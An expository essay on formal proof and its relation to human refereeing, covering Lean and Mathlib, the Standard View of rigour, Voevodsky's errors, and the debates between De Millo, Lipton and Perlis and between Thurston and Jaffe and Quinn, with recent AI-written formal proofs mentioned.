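# Formal verification as a standard of proof, and how it differs from what people can check in practice

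## What a proof is, and three ways of checking one

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement to follow from premises one already accepts. For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check such an argument was for another person to read it. In formal verification, a newer method, somebody writes the proof in an exact symbolic language and a computer checks every step against fixed rules. Until recently this was slow and rare. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to pack spheres, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that it took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Mathematicians now have to decide more often what should count as a verified result: one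 that experts have refereed, one that somebody has checked as far as time allowed, or one that a machine has checked from end to end.

### Formal and informal proofs

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof as a starting point. An inference rule is a pattern for getting a new statement from earlier ones. The most familiar rule lets one conclude B from A and "if A then B".

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a formal proof that the mathematician David Hilbert set down about a century ago. A formal proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows by the rule above from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. A statement is provable if some such sequence ends with it. The definition doesn't refer to meaning or to a reader, so a machine can check whether a sequence is a proof just by comparing strings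 of symbols.

Hardly anyone writes mathematics as formal proofs, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with proofs strictly in Hilbert's system. Journals print informal proofs, which are written for human readers and deliberately leave out the steps those readers can supply. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024) points out that a proof with every detail written out would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. Which steps are safe to leave out depends on the reader, because a step that is obvious to one mathematician may take another a long time to work out.

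### The sum of two even numbers

The theorem that the sum of two even integers is even has an informal proof that fits on one line. If the numbers are 2a and 2b, their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even. A formal proof must also state what the reader of the informal proof fills in without being told.

1. It needs a definition. An integer n is even when there is an integer k with n = 2k.
2. It needs names. Call the two numbers m and n. From "m is even" a rule allows one to pick an a with m = 2a, and from "n is even" a b with n = 2b. The second name must be new. Anyone who used a twice would have proved the theorem only for m = n.
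3. It needs a rule for replacing equals by equals, which turns m + n into 2a + 2b.
4. It needs the distributive law, 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. In most systems this is itself a theorem, with its own proof by induction from the definitions of addition and multiplication.
5. It has to return to the definition: a + b is an integer and m + n is twice that integer, so the k that the definition asks for exists.
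6. It has to generalize. The argument used nothing about m and n except that they are even, so the conclusion holds for every such pair.

In Lean, the formal language that mathematicians use most, the whole thing can look like this:

```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, mul_add]⟩
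```

The first three lines state formally that if the integers m and n are each twice an integer, then so is their sum (ℤ stands for the integers, ∃ for "there exists"). The two "obtain" lines name those two integers a and b. The last line gives a + b as the integer that doubles to m + n, and justifies this by two substitutions and the distributive law, called mul_add.

The extra work matters little for a theorem this small, but it is a real burden in research. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) reports that arguments from geometric intuition have no direct translation into Lean, and that many short proofs become long and tedious. The paper also describes this as a strength, because the steps that research papers skip as obvious can contain subtle mistakes.

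### Refereeing

Refereeing is a journal's review of a paper by experts before publication. Referees for a mathematics journal judge whether the result is important and whether it is correct. At leading journals, editors first collect what Greiffenhagen (2023) describes as "quick opinions" on importance from senior mathematicians, and they send only the papers that do well to someone who will check the proofs. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, divides refereeing into five questions: whether the arguments are free of gaps, whether the theorems mean what the introduction claims, whether the result is new and matters, whether others can read and use it, and, by extension, who should get the jobs and prizes.

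The official standard for correctness is moderate. The American Mathematical Society (2005) tells editors in its ethical guidelines to accept a paper only if they are "reasonably certain" that it is correct. According to the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021), editors normally seek the referee's opinion on correctness, but the author is ultimately responsible for it. One editor whom Greiffenhagen interviewed put the author's share of the responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%, knowing that these add up to more than 100%.

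In his 95 interviews, mostly with editors, Greiffenhagen also asked what referees do. They spend eight to ten hours on a paper on average, though one remembered six weeks of doing nothing else. They rarely go line by line. They look for the skeleton of the argument, find the few places where something new has to happen, and read those closely, along with anything that looks suspicious. Usually there is a single report, because editors regard a second one as a waste of scarce labour. (The International Mathematical Union recommends at least three.)

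Refereeing became a requirement only recently. The historian Baldwin (2017), in *In referees we trust?*, gives William Whewell the better claim to having started it, because he proposed in 1831 that the Royal Society in London commission written reports on the papers it received. Popular accounts credit Henry Oldenburg, who started the Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, but Baldwin found that he rarely asked for outside opinions and simply printed what interested him. For more than a century after Whewell's proposal, a journal could do without referees and lose no standing. Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review* in 1936 because the editor had shown it to an anonymous specialist without his permission, and that journal made refereeing official policy for all papers only in the 1960s. By the end of the Cold War, scientists treated peer review as a condition of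 respectability. Baldwin links the change, at least in the United States, to politicians' doubts about what public money for research was buying.

### Checking against a deadline

A time-bounded check must end in a verdict within a fixed amount of time or computation. The checker may be a person with an afternoon free or a program that stops after an hour. The limit matters only when time runs out before the checker has found an error or finished the proof. Whoever sets up the check must decide in advance whether to accept or reject a proof in that case. Rejecting it means that correct proofs will fail for being long, while accepting it lets through any error in the unexamined part.

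A checker can also choose how to spend the time: read from the beginning, go straight to the doubtful places, or sample. Sampling is weak against a single mistake. Somebody with time for 100 randomly chosen steps out of 1,000 has one chance in ten of landing on the only faulty one, and one faulty step is enough to ruin a proof. (Mathematical models of bounded checking treat such trade-offs exactly.)

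Most referees have limited time to check a paper. The International Mathematical Union expects them to keep to an agreed schedule, and a referee with ten hours for a fifty-page paper has twelve minutes a page. But a referee who gets stuck can ask the editor for more time or ask the author to fill a gap.

### Machine checking

A proof assistant is software that people or AI systems use to write and check formal statements and proofs. There are many, including Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (until recently called Coq). Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians.

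Lean processes the six lines of source text above in several stages, described in its reference manual, before it accepts or rejects the proof. A parser turns the characters into a tree that shows how the symbols group together. Macro expansion then replaces convenient notation with more basic notation. Next, elaboration translates the result into Lean's core language and fills in what the author left implicit, for instance that this 2 is an integer and that this + is addition of integers. Commands such as "obtain" and "rw" are tactics, small programs that construct pieces of the proof. The final result is a proof object, one long expression in the core language that records every application of every rule. For the theorem about even numbers, the proof object takes m, n and the two assumptions, extracts a and b, and returns the number a + b together with a chain of equalities that ends in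 m + n = 2(a + b).

The proof assistant passes the proof object to its kernel, the small part that alone decides whether to accept the proof. Lean's core language is a type theory, in which every expression has a type; for example, 3 has the type "integer". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel therefore computes the type of the proof object and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

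This arrangement means that users need not trust most of the software. According to Lean's manual, the kernel only checks proof objects, so a faulty tactic cannot make the system unsound, because the kernel rejects any bad object the tactic builds. The same applies to a proof that an AI wrote by methods nobody can follow. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, these guarantees hold only if someone exports the proof object to a file and checks it separately; otherwise the user also relies on the elaborator and the parser. Kernels are programs too, and can have faults. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

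Lean users build on earlier results instead of starting from the axioms each time. Anyone can cite the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which began in 2017. People review what goes into it. In October 2026, Hales put it at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. The distributive law in the example comes from Mathlib, which also contains the theorem about even numbers itself, so a user can write its name, Even.add, instead of the whole proof. Readers of an informal paper have to take "it is well known that" on trust, whereas a theorem cited from Mathlib has its own proof object, which the kernel can check again.

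The library also affects how long formal proofs are. The usual measure is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) calls a factor of 4 typical and 10 not unusual. Its own factor was slightly below 1, at 240 lines, because an earlier project had already formalized the background and automatic search found many of the steps. The factor also varies within a project. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), one chapter grew from about 240 lines of detailed informal plan to about 650 lines of Lean, while a four-line proof became 40 lines. Counting statements instead of lines gives a larger gap. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) examines a combinatorics theorem whose informal proof has 17 labelled statements,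 such as theorems and lemmas, and finds at least 910 declarations in the Lean version. Formal proofs by AI can be much longer than necessary. Hales mentions one, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, that shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning.

Length is seldom an obstacle for the kernel. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, independently written checkers receive all of Mathlib as 112.1 million lines of exported proof objects, and the fastest accepts it in 63 seconds. The test has a time limit of 68.7 minutes, so it is a time-bounded check as well as a machine check, but these checkers finish early.

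A kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, while a referee also judges whether the result is worth publishing. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician and former journal editor Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 + 18 = 35, which Lean will certify but no journal would publish.

### Truth, proof, checking and understanding

People often confuse four things that can hold separately: a statement is true, it has a proof, a person or a computer has checked the proof, and someone understands the proof.

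Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates these differences. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. This was already true in the seventeenth century, when Pierre de Fermat asserted it without publishing a proof. In Hilbert's sense a proof may exist before anyone finds it, but in the ordinary sense the theorem had none until the 1990s. Andrew Wiles announced one in June 1993. As Fukui recounts, questions from a referee, Nick Katz, then exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took a year to repair. An expert could have understood the plan of the 1993 argument while the argument was still incomplete. The repaired proof appeared in 1995, and specialists had been familiar with it for three decades before a kernel accepted a formal version in 2026.

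The order was different for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a formal proof written with Anthropic's model Claude. Kernels accepted it within a day, though Alpöge wrote at the time that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

Some of the four imply others under certain conditions. A statement with a proof is true if the axioms are true and the rules never derive a false statement from true ones. But a true statement may not have a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a system of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a machine, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. A successful check is evidence that a proof exists, and that evidence is as reliable as the checker.

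The word "proof" has a looser sense in empirical science, where conclusions rest on measurements as well as reasoning, and later measurements can overturn them. Readers can in principle repeat the whole argument of a mathematics paper by reading it, but with a laboratory report they must trust that the apparatus worked as described.

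## The view that a correct proof is one that can be made formal

Many mathematicians who never write formal proofs still hold that an informal proof is correct if and only if somebody could turn it into a formal one. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) calls this the standard view and considers it almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians today.

Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, states the Standard View for theorems: an informal statement is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a derivation, the philosophers' word for a formal proof. On this view, people can turn any correct informal proof into a derivation with enough work, and a derivation is enough to justify the informal statement. The version for theorems and the version for proofs differ when someone gives a bad proof of a true theorem. The theorem has a derivation, which a better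 mathematician might reach by another route, but that doesn't make the bad proof correct. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* bases its argument on this difference.

Nobody has to produce the derivation, as long as someone could. In his 1934 dissertation at Göttingen, the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane noticed that long stretches of formal proofs are trivial, and he listed some 20 to 25 routine moves, such as "substitute the definitions", from which a reader could reconstruct those stretches. In a 1986 book he called a proof in practice a sketch, detailed enough "to make possible a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof". Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who rewrote much of mathematics from its foundations, thought an author could stop once translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

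One objection to this view is that most mathematicians cannot recite the axioms of any formal system, so such a system can hardly be their standard. Avigad compares the axioms to a building's foundations, which most occupants leave to contractors unless something goes wrong. Mathematicians work with numbers, sets and functions, and logicians have shown how to define these in each of the main systems. Another objection is that there are several formal systems, and it is unclear which one counts. But the systems can generally interpret one another, so the choice makes no difference for most theorems. When it does, as with proofs that need unusually strong axioms, the people involved generally know it.

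### Indicating a derivation or translating into one

The philosopher Jody Azzouni gave an influential version of the view in 2004. On his account, an ordinary proof indicates that a machine-checkable derivation exists. He denies that the proof abbreviates the derivation or can be reduced to it. He wanted to explain why mathematicians agree to such a remarkable degree about which proofs are correct, and he proposed that the proofs they agree on are the ones that succeed in indicating a derivation. In later work he treated formal proof as a public norm, in the sense that mathematicians would stop accepting an informal proof if it became clear that no formal analogue could reproduce its steps. But a mathematician can know the theorem without being able to produce the derivation.

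Hamami's view is stricter. He holds that the rigorous proofs are exactly those that a routine translation would turn into formal ones, and he describes this translation as a three-stage procedure. For example, in the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, one step to be translated is "p² is even, so p is even".

1. The reader breaks up every step that isn't immediately clear until each remaining step applies a rule learned in training. "If p² is even, then p is even" is such a rule, and most mathematicians apply it without thinking.
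2. The reader replaces each learned rule by the argument that originally justified it. Here, if p were odd, say p = 2k + 1, then p² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 would be odd too. This goes on until only elementary logic and the starting axioms are left.
3. The reader rewrites the result in the language of a formal system. Proof assistants can already do most of this.

John A. Robinson had objected in 1997 that such translation is far from routine. He wrote that people who try it find it surprisingly difficult, and that it often feels like a new mathematical problem. Hamami answers that "routine" here means mechanical, and a mechanical procedure can be very hard to carry out. He prefers to compare the translation to a compiler turning a readable program into machine code.

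That answer is convincing for the second and third stages but less so for the first, where somebody has to find a way of breaking up each step. Hamami builds this ability into his model of a trained mathematician, then shows that any proof such a mathematician would judge rigorous has a formal translation. Whether real mathematicians judge proofs this way is, as he acknowledges, an empirical question, and examples of them judging differently would count against the view. Avigad thinks the model is essentially right but too strict. Readers often accept a step long before they have broken it down into rules they know, because it resembles one they have seen or because they can picture why it holds.

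So the two versions can differ on a particular proof. Suppose a diagram convinces every expert that a theorem must follow by standard methods, but none of them could say how to break the argument down. Azzouni could allow that the diagram indicates a derivation, but Hamami could not call the argument rigorous.

### The arithmetic of long proofs

Avigad's main interest is in a problem that both versions face. Because one wrong step ruins a formal proof, a reader who accepts an informal one is betting on a long chain without a bad link. If each step has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

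1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, which would be very careful work, a proof of 1,000 steps has about a 9.5% chance of containing an error. That chance passes one half at around 6,900 steps and reaches about 63% at 10,000. Avigad uses a higher error rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, a reader has only a 37% chance of judging 100 steps all correctly, and less than a 2% chance for 400.

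Proofs of this length are common if one counts the steps a formal proof would need. According to Avigad, a straightforward result in elementary number theory can take thousands of inferences from the axioms of set theory. Buzzard (2021) gives a smaller example in *What is the point of computers?* Multiplying out (x + y)(x + 2y)(x + 3y) takes one line of school algebra, but it took about 30 lines in early proof assistants, which had to work directly from the axioms. Most of those lines only rearranged brackets and reordered terms.

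Papers also rely on other papers. If a theorem depends on 50 earlier results and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them hold is about 60%. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, call it a paradox that proofs are models of certainty even though their explicit steps create so many opportunities for error.

The calculation overstates the danger to theorems, mainly because it treats every error as fatal. To illustrate, suppose that 19 out of 20 errors can be repaired. The rate of fatal errors then falls to 1 in 200,000 per step, and a proof of 10,000 steps has about a 5% chance of containing one. A misstated lemma, a forgotten special case or a wrong sign usually takes the author an afternoon to fix. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) describes several flawed proofs that mathematicians corrected because the overall plan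 was robust. Even if an error can't be repaired and the proof fails, the theorem may still be true and somebody may prove it another way.

The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong. Errors cluster, because an author who has misunderstood a definition will make the same mistake throughout one paper and may make none in the next. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more papers with no errors.

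### How readers can be right about derivations they never see

Theorems survive errors in their proofs because the errors can be repaired. Avigad also asks why readers are so often right about something as fragile as a formal proof. He argues that they don't judge it symbol by symbol. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters and their motives, but can't say how many times the letter p occurs. Judging a proof is feasible if it is more like describing the characters than counting letters, and he thinks mathematicians write proofs in ways that make it so.

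A proof modelled on a familiar one leaves the reader less to check. Every whole number factors into primes in essentially one way, and the same is true of the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole. A reader who knows the first proof can check the second by looking only at where the two kinds of number differ, mainly whether division with remainder still works.

Mathematicians also tend to state lemmas in a stronger form than the proof needs. Avigad sees a benefit in this, because a strong false statement is easier to catch. Readers know awkward examples to test such statements against. Suppose an author uses (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ in a group where the order of multiplication may matter. A competent reader will think of the smallest group where it does matter, which has six elements, and see that the formula fails there.

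Redundancy also protects results from errors in individual proofs. Mathematicians have published more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, and the theorem would still stand if one of them contained a mistake. Even within a single paper, an author will often mention a second way to get a result. If three independent routes each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

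This also gives Avigad a reason to keep the Standard View. When people set out to formalize a theorem, they assume that a correct proof can be formalized, and argue only about how to do it and how long it will take. When they hit an obstacle, they conclude that the source contains an error or omission, not that it is correct but impossible to formalize.

Avigad offers his list as first steps and doesn't measure how much any of these habits reduces the error rate. The figure of one in 64 also holds only if the three routes are independent. Readers' checks need to be independent too, since ten readers who all trust the author for the same reason may provide little more assurance than one.

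### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who received the Fields Medal in 2002, made one error in his work that he could repair and one that he couldn't. Voevodsky (2014) gave the dates for both in *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

The repairable error was a false key lemma in "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. The paper was part of an effort to construct motivic cohomology, a theory for studying shapes defined by polynomial equations. A 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in the same field had relied on a lemma with a faulty proof. The correction, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, did not become public until 1993. Voevodsky and his collaborators avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on Voevodsky's paper instead.

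From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own research without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He could not save the lemma, but he proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications. The corrected version appeared in 2006, about 13 years after the original.

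The other error was worse. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published what they believed was a proof of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's that connects two classes of objects, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument implying that their main result was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper.

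He gave reasons for both delays. In the first case, the argument was technical, resembled arguments known to be correct, and came from a trusted author. He said readers hardly ever check such an argument in detail. In the second case, Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step, so nobody could tell which of the two papers contained the mistake. Other researchers had doubts and quietly stopped using the result, but no one challenged Kapranov and Voevodsky, who had strong reputations by then.

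The safeguards that Avigad describes failed in these cases. The seminars seemed to provide independent checks, but their members shared a reason not to look closely. A counterexample like Simpson's should expose an error, but his led to a stalemate. A formal proof of either side's claim could have ended the stalemate in 1998 without anyone finding the faulty step, provided both sides agreed on the formal statement.

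Voevodsky said that around 2000 he could find no practical proof assistant, and that computer verification was almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians. He had begun work on what he called 2-theories. Errors in much simpler arguments had taken years to surface, so he doubted that anyone would catch his mistakes in the new work. In an email of 10 September 2002, reproduced on the website of UniMath, a library of formal proofs, he asked whether a colleague knew anyone who worked on computers for pure mathematics. He later developed univalent foundations, an alternative to set theory that he intended for everyday work with a proof assistant. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant, and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

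### From "could" to "has"

Voevodsky went beyond the Standard View. Scientific American's *Voevodsky's Mathematical Revolution* reports a talk in which he predicted that mathematicians would soon consider a theorem proven only after a computer had verified it. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), his reason was that some branches of mathematics had become so complex that there was "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes".

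Hales reached a similar position after the referees of his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture could not vouch for its computer code. He has called formal proof the ultimate standard, while granting that mathematicians generally work some way below it. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Hales (2013) gives the example of Clement Lam, who held his own work to a strict standard. In 1989 Lam finished a calculation that took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer and ruled out a finite geometry called the projective plane of order 10. He called this an experimental result rather than a proof, because programming mistakes are so easy to make and nobody had repeated the work independently.

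One can accept the Standard View and reject this stronger demand, as Bourbaki did. The group took formal proof as its measure of correctness but thought it absurd to write one out, since even the smallest proof at the start of its treatise would need several hundred symbols. Getting from the view to the demand requires the further premise that human readers are not good enough at telling which proofs could be made formal. De Toffoli (2024) states part of this premise in *Proofs for a Price*, writing that proofs "do not wear their correctness on their sleeve".

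Voevodsky's cases support this premise only for some proofs. He chose them because they went wrong, so they don't show how often proofs go wrong in general. Both were long technical arguments in young fields with few competent readers, and the demand for formal proof is most persuasive for proofs like these. Bourbaki's argument that formalizing proofs takes too much work has lost much of its force since AI systems began to write formal proofs in days.

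Some criticism of the Standard View applies instead to the stronger demand that a proof actually be formalized. Granville jokes that, for Avigad, a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze must have become a theorem only when others checked it in Lean. But Avigad requires only that a formal derivation exist, so on his account the result was a theorem all along. The joke applies more to Voevodsky's prediction.

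### Proofs before formal logic

Gottlob Frege published the first adequate system of formal logic in 1879, more than two thousand years after Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. People who read Euclid's proof in the meantime were surely justified in believing the theorem, though they had no notion of a formal derivation. Michael Detlefsen similarly argued that rigour and formalization seem to be independent concerns, because mathematicians today rarely formalize their proofs but can usually tell whether a proof is rigorous.

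Hamami replies that this confuses how people judge a proof with what condition the proof must meet for their judgement to be right. The Standard View addresses the second question. Euclid's readers judged his arguments by understanding them, and on this view they judged correctly because the arguments had formal translations, whether or not anyone could have written them. Avigad adds that if rigour had nothing to do with formalization, it would be a mystery why accepted proofs can be formalized in proof assistants whenever people make the effort.

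Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, offer another explanation for that success. They argue that logicians designed their systems to fit the proofs that mathematicians already accepted. If so, we should expect a good fit, and it gives no reason to think that the derivation makes the proof correct. The accepted proofs did come first, but a standard drawn from practice can still be used to correct that practice. When a formalization project gets stuck on a step in a published proof, mathematicians now suspect an error in the proof before they suspect a problem with the logic.

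### Derivations nobody has seen

The harder objection concerns justification. A mathematician comes to believe a theorem by reading its proof. Nobody has written down the formal derivation, so it is difficult to see how it could contribute to anyone's reasons for believing the theorem.

Larvor (2016), in *Why the Naïve Derivation Recipe Model Cannot Explain How Mathematicians' Proofs Secure Mathematical Knowledge*, argues that this view leads to a regress. Suppose an informal proof works by convincing the reader that a derivation of the theorem exists. The existence of that derivation is itself a mathematical claim, which the informal proof must establish. If it can do so only by convincing the reader that a second derivation exists, the same problem arises again. If it can establish the claim directly, it is unclear why it couldn't have established the original theorem directly.

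In *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, Tanswell (2015) raises a different objection, mainly against Azzouni. An informal proof has many formal counterparts, which differ in the system they use, in their definitions and in how they fill the gaps. If the informal proof's correctness depends on them, something has to determine which ones count. Otherwise the same informal proof could correspond to one formal proof that is correct and another that isn't.

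Hamami replies to Larvor that the reader first judges the proof rigorous by ordinary means, and only then may infer that a derivation exists. He replies to Tanswell that the relevant formal proofs are those that the routine translation produces, and that it can produce only correct ones from a proof the reader has correctly judged rigorous. Avigad goes further and counts having many formal counterparts as an advantage. If an argument can be completed in many ways, a few small mistakes need not undermine a reader's confidence that at least one of those ways works.

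These replies preserve the view as an account of correctness, but weaken it as an account of how readers know that a proof is correct. Hamami's guarantee covers only proofs that readers have judged correctly, and the seminars that studied Voevodsky's paper would have said they had judged it correctly. If the reader's judgement comes first, its justification comes from the informal proof and the training and checking behind it. Avigad largely accepts this, taking Tanswell's criticism to bear more on how mathematicians know things than on what makes a proof correct. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, has since argued for several models of rigour side by side, including the Standard View.

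A derivation can give someone a reason to believe a theorem once it has been written and checked. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argued that, as things stood, no link between proofs and unseen derivations could add to anyone's confidence in a theorem. He doubted that some complex theorems had derivations short enough for any physical device to check. But he granted that if people could produce reasonably short derivations, confidence would increase significantly. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a formal proof that anyone with a computer can check again. Most published theorems have no such proof, and confidence in them still depends on the people who read their proofs.

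## The view that a proof is what mathematicians accept and understand

Some writers think that this dependence on readers is what makes mathematics reliable, and that formal proof cannot replace it. The best-known argument for this view began as an attack on program verification. In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped that proving programs correct by formal logic would make them as sure of programs as mathematicians are of theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that mathematicians don't get their confidence from formal logic. The paper still divides people. Lipton (2019) reported, in *A Polemical Overreach?*, that an editor had chosen it for a collection of 46 classics of computer science despite a colleague's complaint about its "polemical overreach".

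### How a theorem earns belief

The argument starts from the observation that publishing a proof does not make anyone believe the theorem. Stanisław Ulam estimated that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year. Mathematicians ignored most of these theorems, and some were false. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in the proof eleven years later.

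De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese team who worked on the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that records how spheres can wrap around a shape. Their results contradicted each other. The teams exchanged proofs, and each badly wanted to find the other's mistake, but neither could. Opinion shifted only when a third team reached the American result with a different proof.

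Confidence in a theorem must therefore come from something besides its proof, and the paper traces it to what other people do with the theorem. A mathematician first explains the theorem to a colleague at a blackboard. If friends find it neither exciting nor believable, a wise mathematician reconsiders it. Otherwise, the mathematician writes a draft, which goes to referees and then to a wider readership. Readers who are convinced restate the result in their own terms, find other proofs, generalize it, use it in their own work and connect it with other fields. For example, Paul Cohen's method of forcing, which shows that certain questions cannot be settled from the axioms of set theory, was so new in 1964 that hardly anyone understood his proof. Others recast it in algebraic language and found uses for it, and by 1979 graduate students routinely learned it.

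Formal verifications of programs don't get this treatment. They are long and shallow, and a proof for even a small program can fill dozens of pages. Nobody would sketch one on a napkin or stop a colleague in the hall to explain it. Nor would anyone study somebody else's verification to borrow from it, because it might not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. The authors concluded that if nobody reads a verification, people can only believe it blindly or not believe it at all.

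They disagreed with the Standard View about where confidence in a theorem comes from, but did not reject the view altogether. According to the paper, once mathematicians are satisfied with a theorem, they take it to be true in the sense that formal logic could demonstrate it.

The last step of the argument, from "nobody reads it" to "nobody has a reason to believe it", is the weak one. People trust a calculator without following its circuits because it has a long record of right answers and other calculators agree with it. Proof checkers had no such record in 1979, so it was fair to call trust in them blind, but that objection holds only while they lack one. The homotopy story also weakens the argument, because at least one of the two proofs was wrong and their expert, highly motivated readers could not say where the error was.

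### Thurston's answer to Jaffe and Quinn

Mathematicians had a similar quarrel among themselves in the 1990s, this time over work with too little proof. In 1993 Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics*, compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences. In their account, mathematicians speculate first, and proofs then test the speculation and reveal things nobody expected. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed speculation but wanted authors to label it. They warned that mixing speculation with established results had harmed fields such as the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation".

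One of their examples was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who had conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind can be cut into pieces with standard geometries. He had proved this for a large class of spaces but never published the full proof. His reply, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), has become the most quoted statement of the view that mathematics exists to produce understanding. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote it often forget he was defending his own work.

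Thurston thought the question to start from was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. The derivative of a function has one standard definition, but he lists seven ways of thinking about it, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best straight-line approximation near a point. A student who knows only the formal definition is missing most of what a mathematician knows about derivatives. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. In Thurston's opinion, few people seriously doubted the result, and the proof was controversial because people still didn't understand why the theorem was true.

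Thurston's most telling evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, although plenty of good problems remained. Thurston blamed this partly on his papers, which were correct but very hard to learn from, and partly on having supplied answers when other people wanted understanding and credit of their own. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed about 1,200 people notes explaining how he thought. This is one man's recollection, and people leave fields for many reasons, but a run of correct and important theorems seems to have set the subject back.

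Thurston also wrote that people are not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but are quite good at sensing where an argument is weak, and that the flow of ideas among experts is more reliable than formal documents. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

Jaffe and Quinn answered this example in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*. They wrote that the experts themselves had said only the details could settle the matter, and that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. They held that "the written documents really are primary", and added that Thurston could learn what he needed by talking to people, but that most mathematicians work far from the main centres, or long after the events, and have only the literature.

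The experts were right that Wiles's approach would work, but wrong if they thought his 1993 argument was a proof. At the time, nobody could have told from their confidence alone whether the gap in the argument would take a year to repair or would make the whole approach fail.

Thurston denied that he wanted a weaker standard of proof, and he called the formalization of mathematics by computer a very worthwhile project. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, object to how later writers cite him. They review studies showing that mathematicians hold diverse and unstable opinions about their own practice, so a quotation from a famous mathematician is poor evidence of what mathematicians generally think.

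### Rav's oracle

Rav (1999) imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. No such machine can exist, because no procedure can decide every mathematical question, but the thought experiment separates knowing that a statement is true from having a proof of it. If mathematicians proved theorems only to learn which statements are true, then with this machine they could stop proving theorems and spend their time on conjectures.

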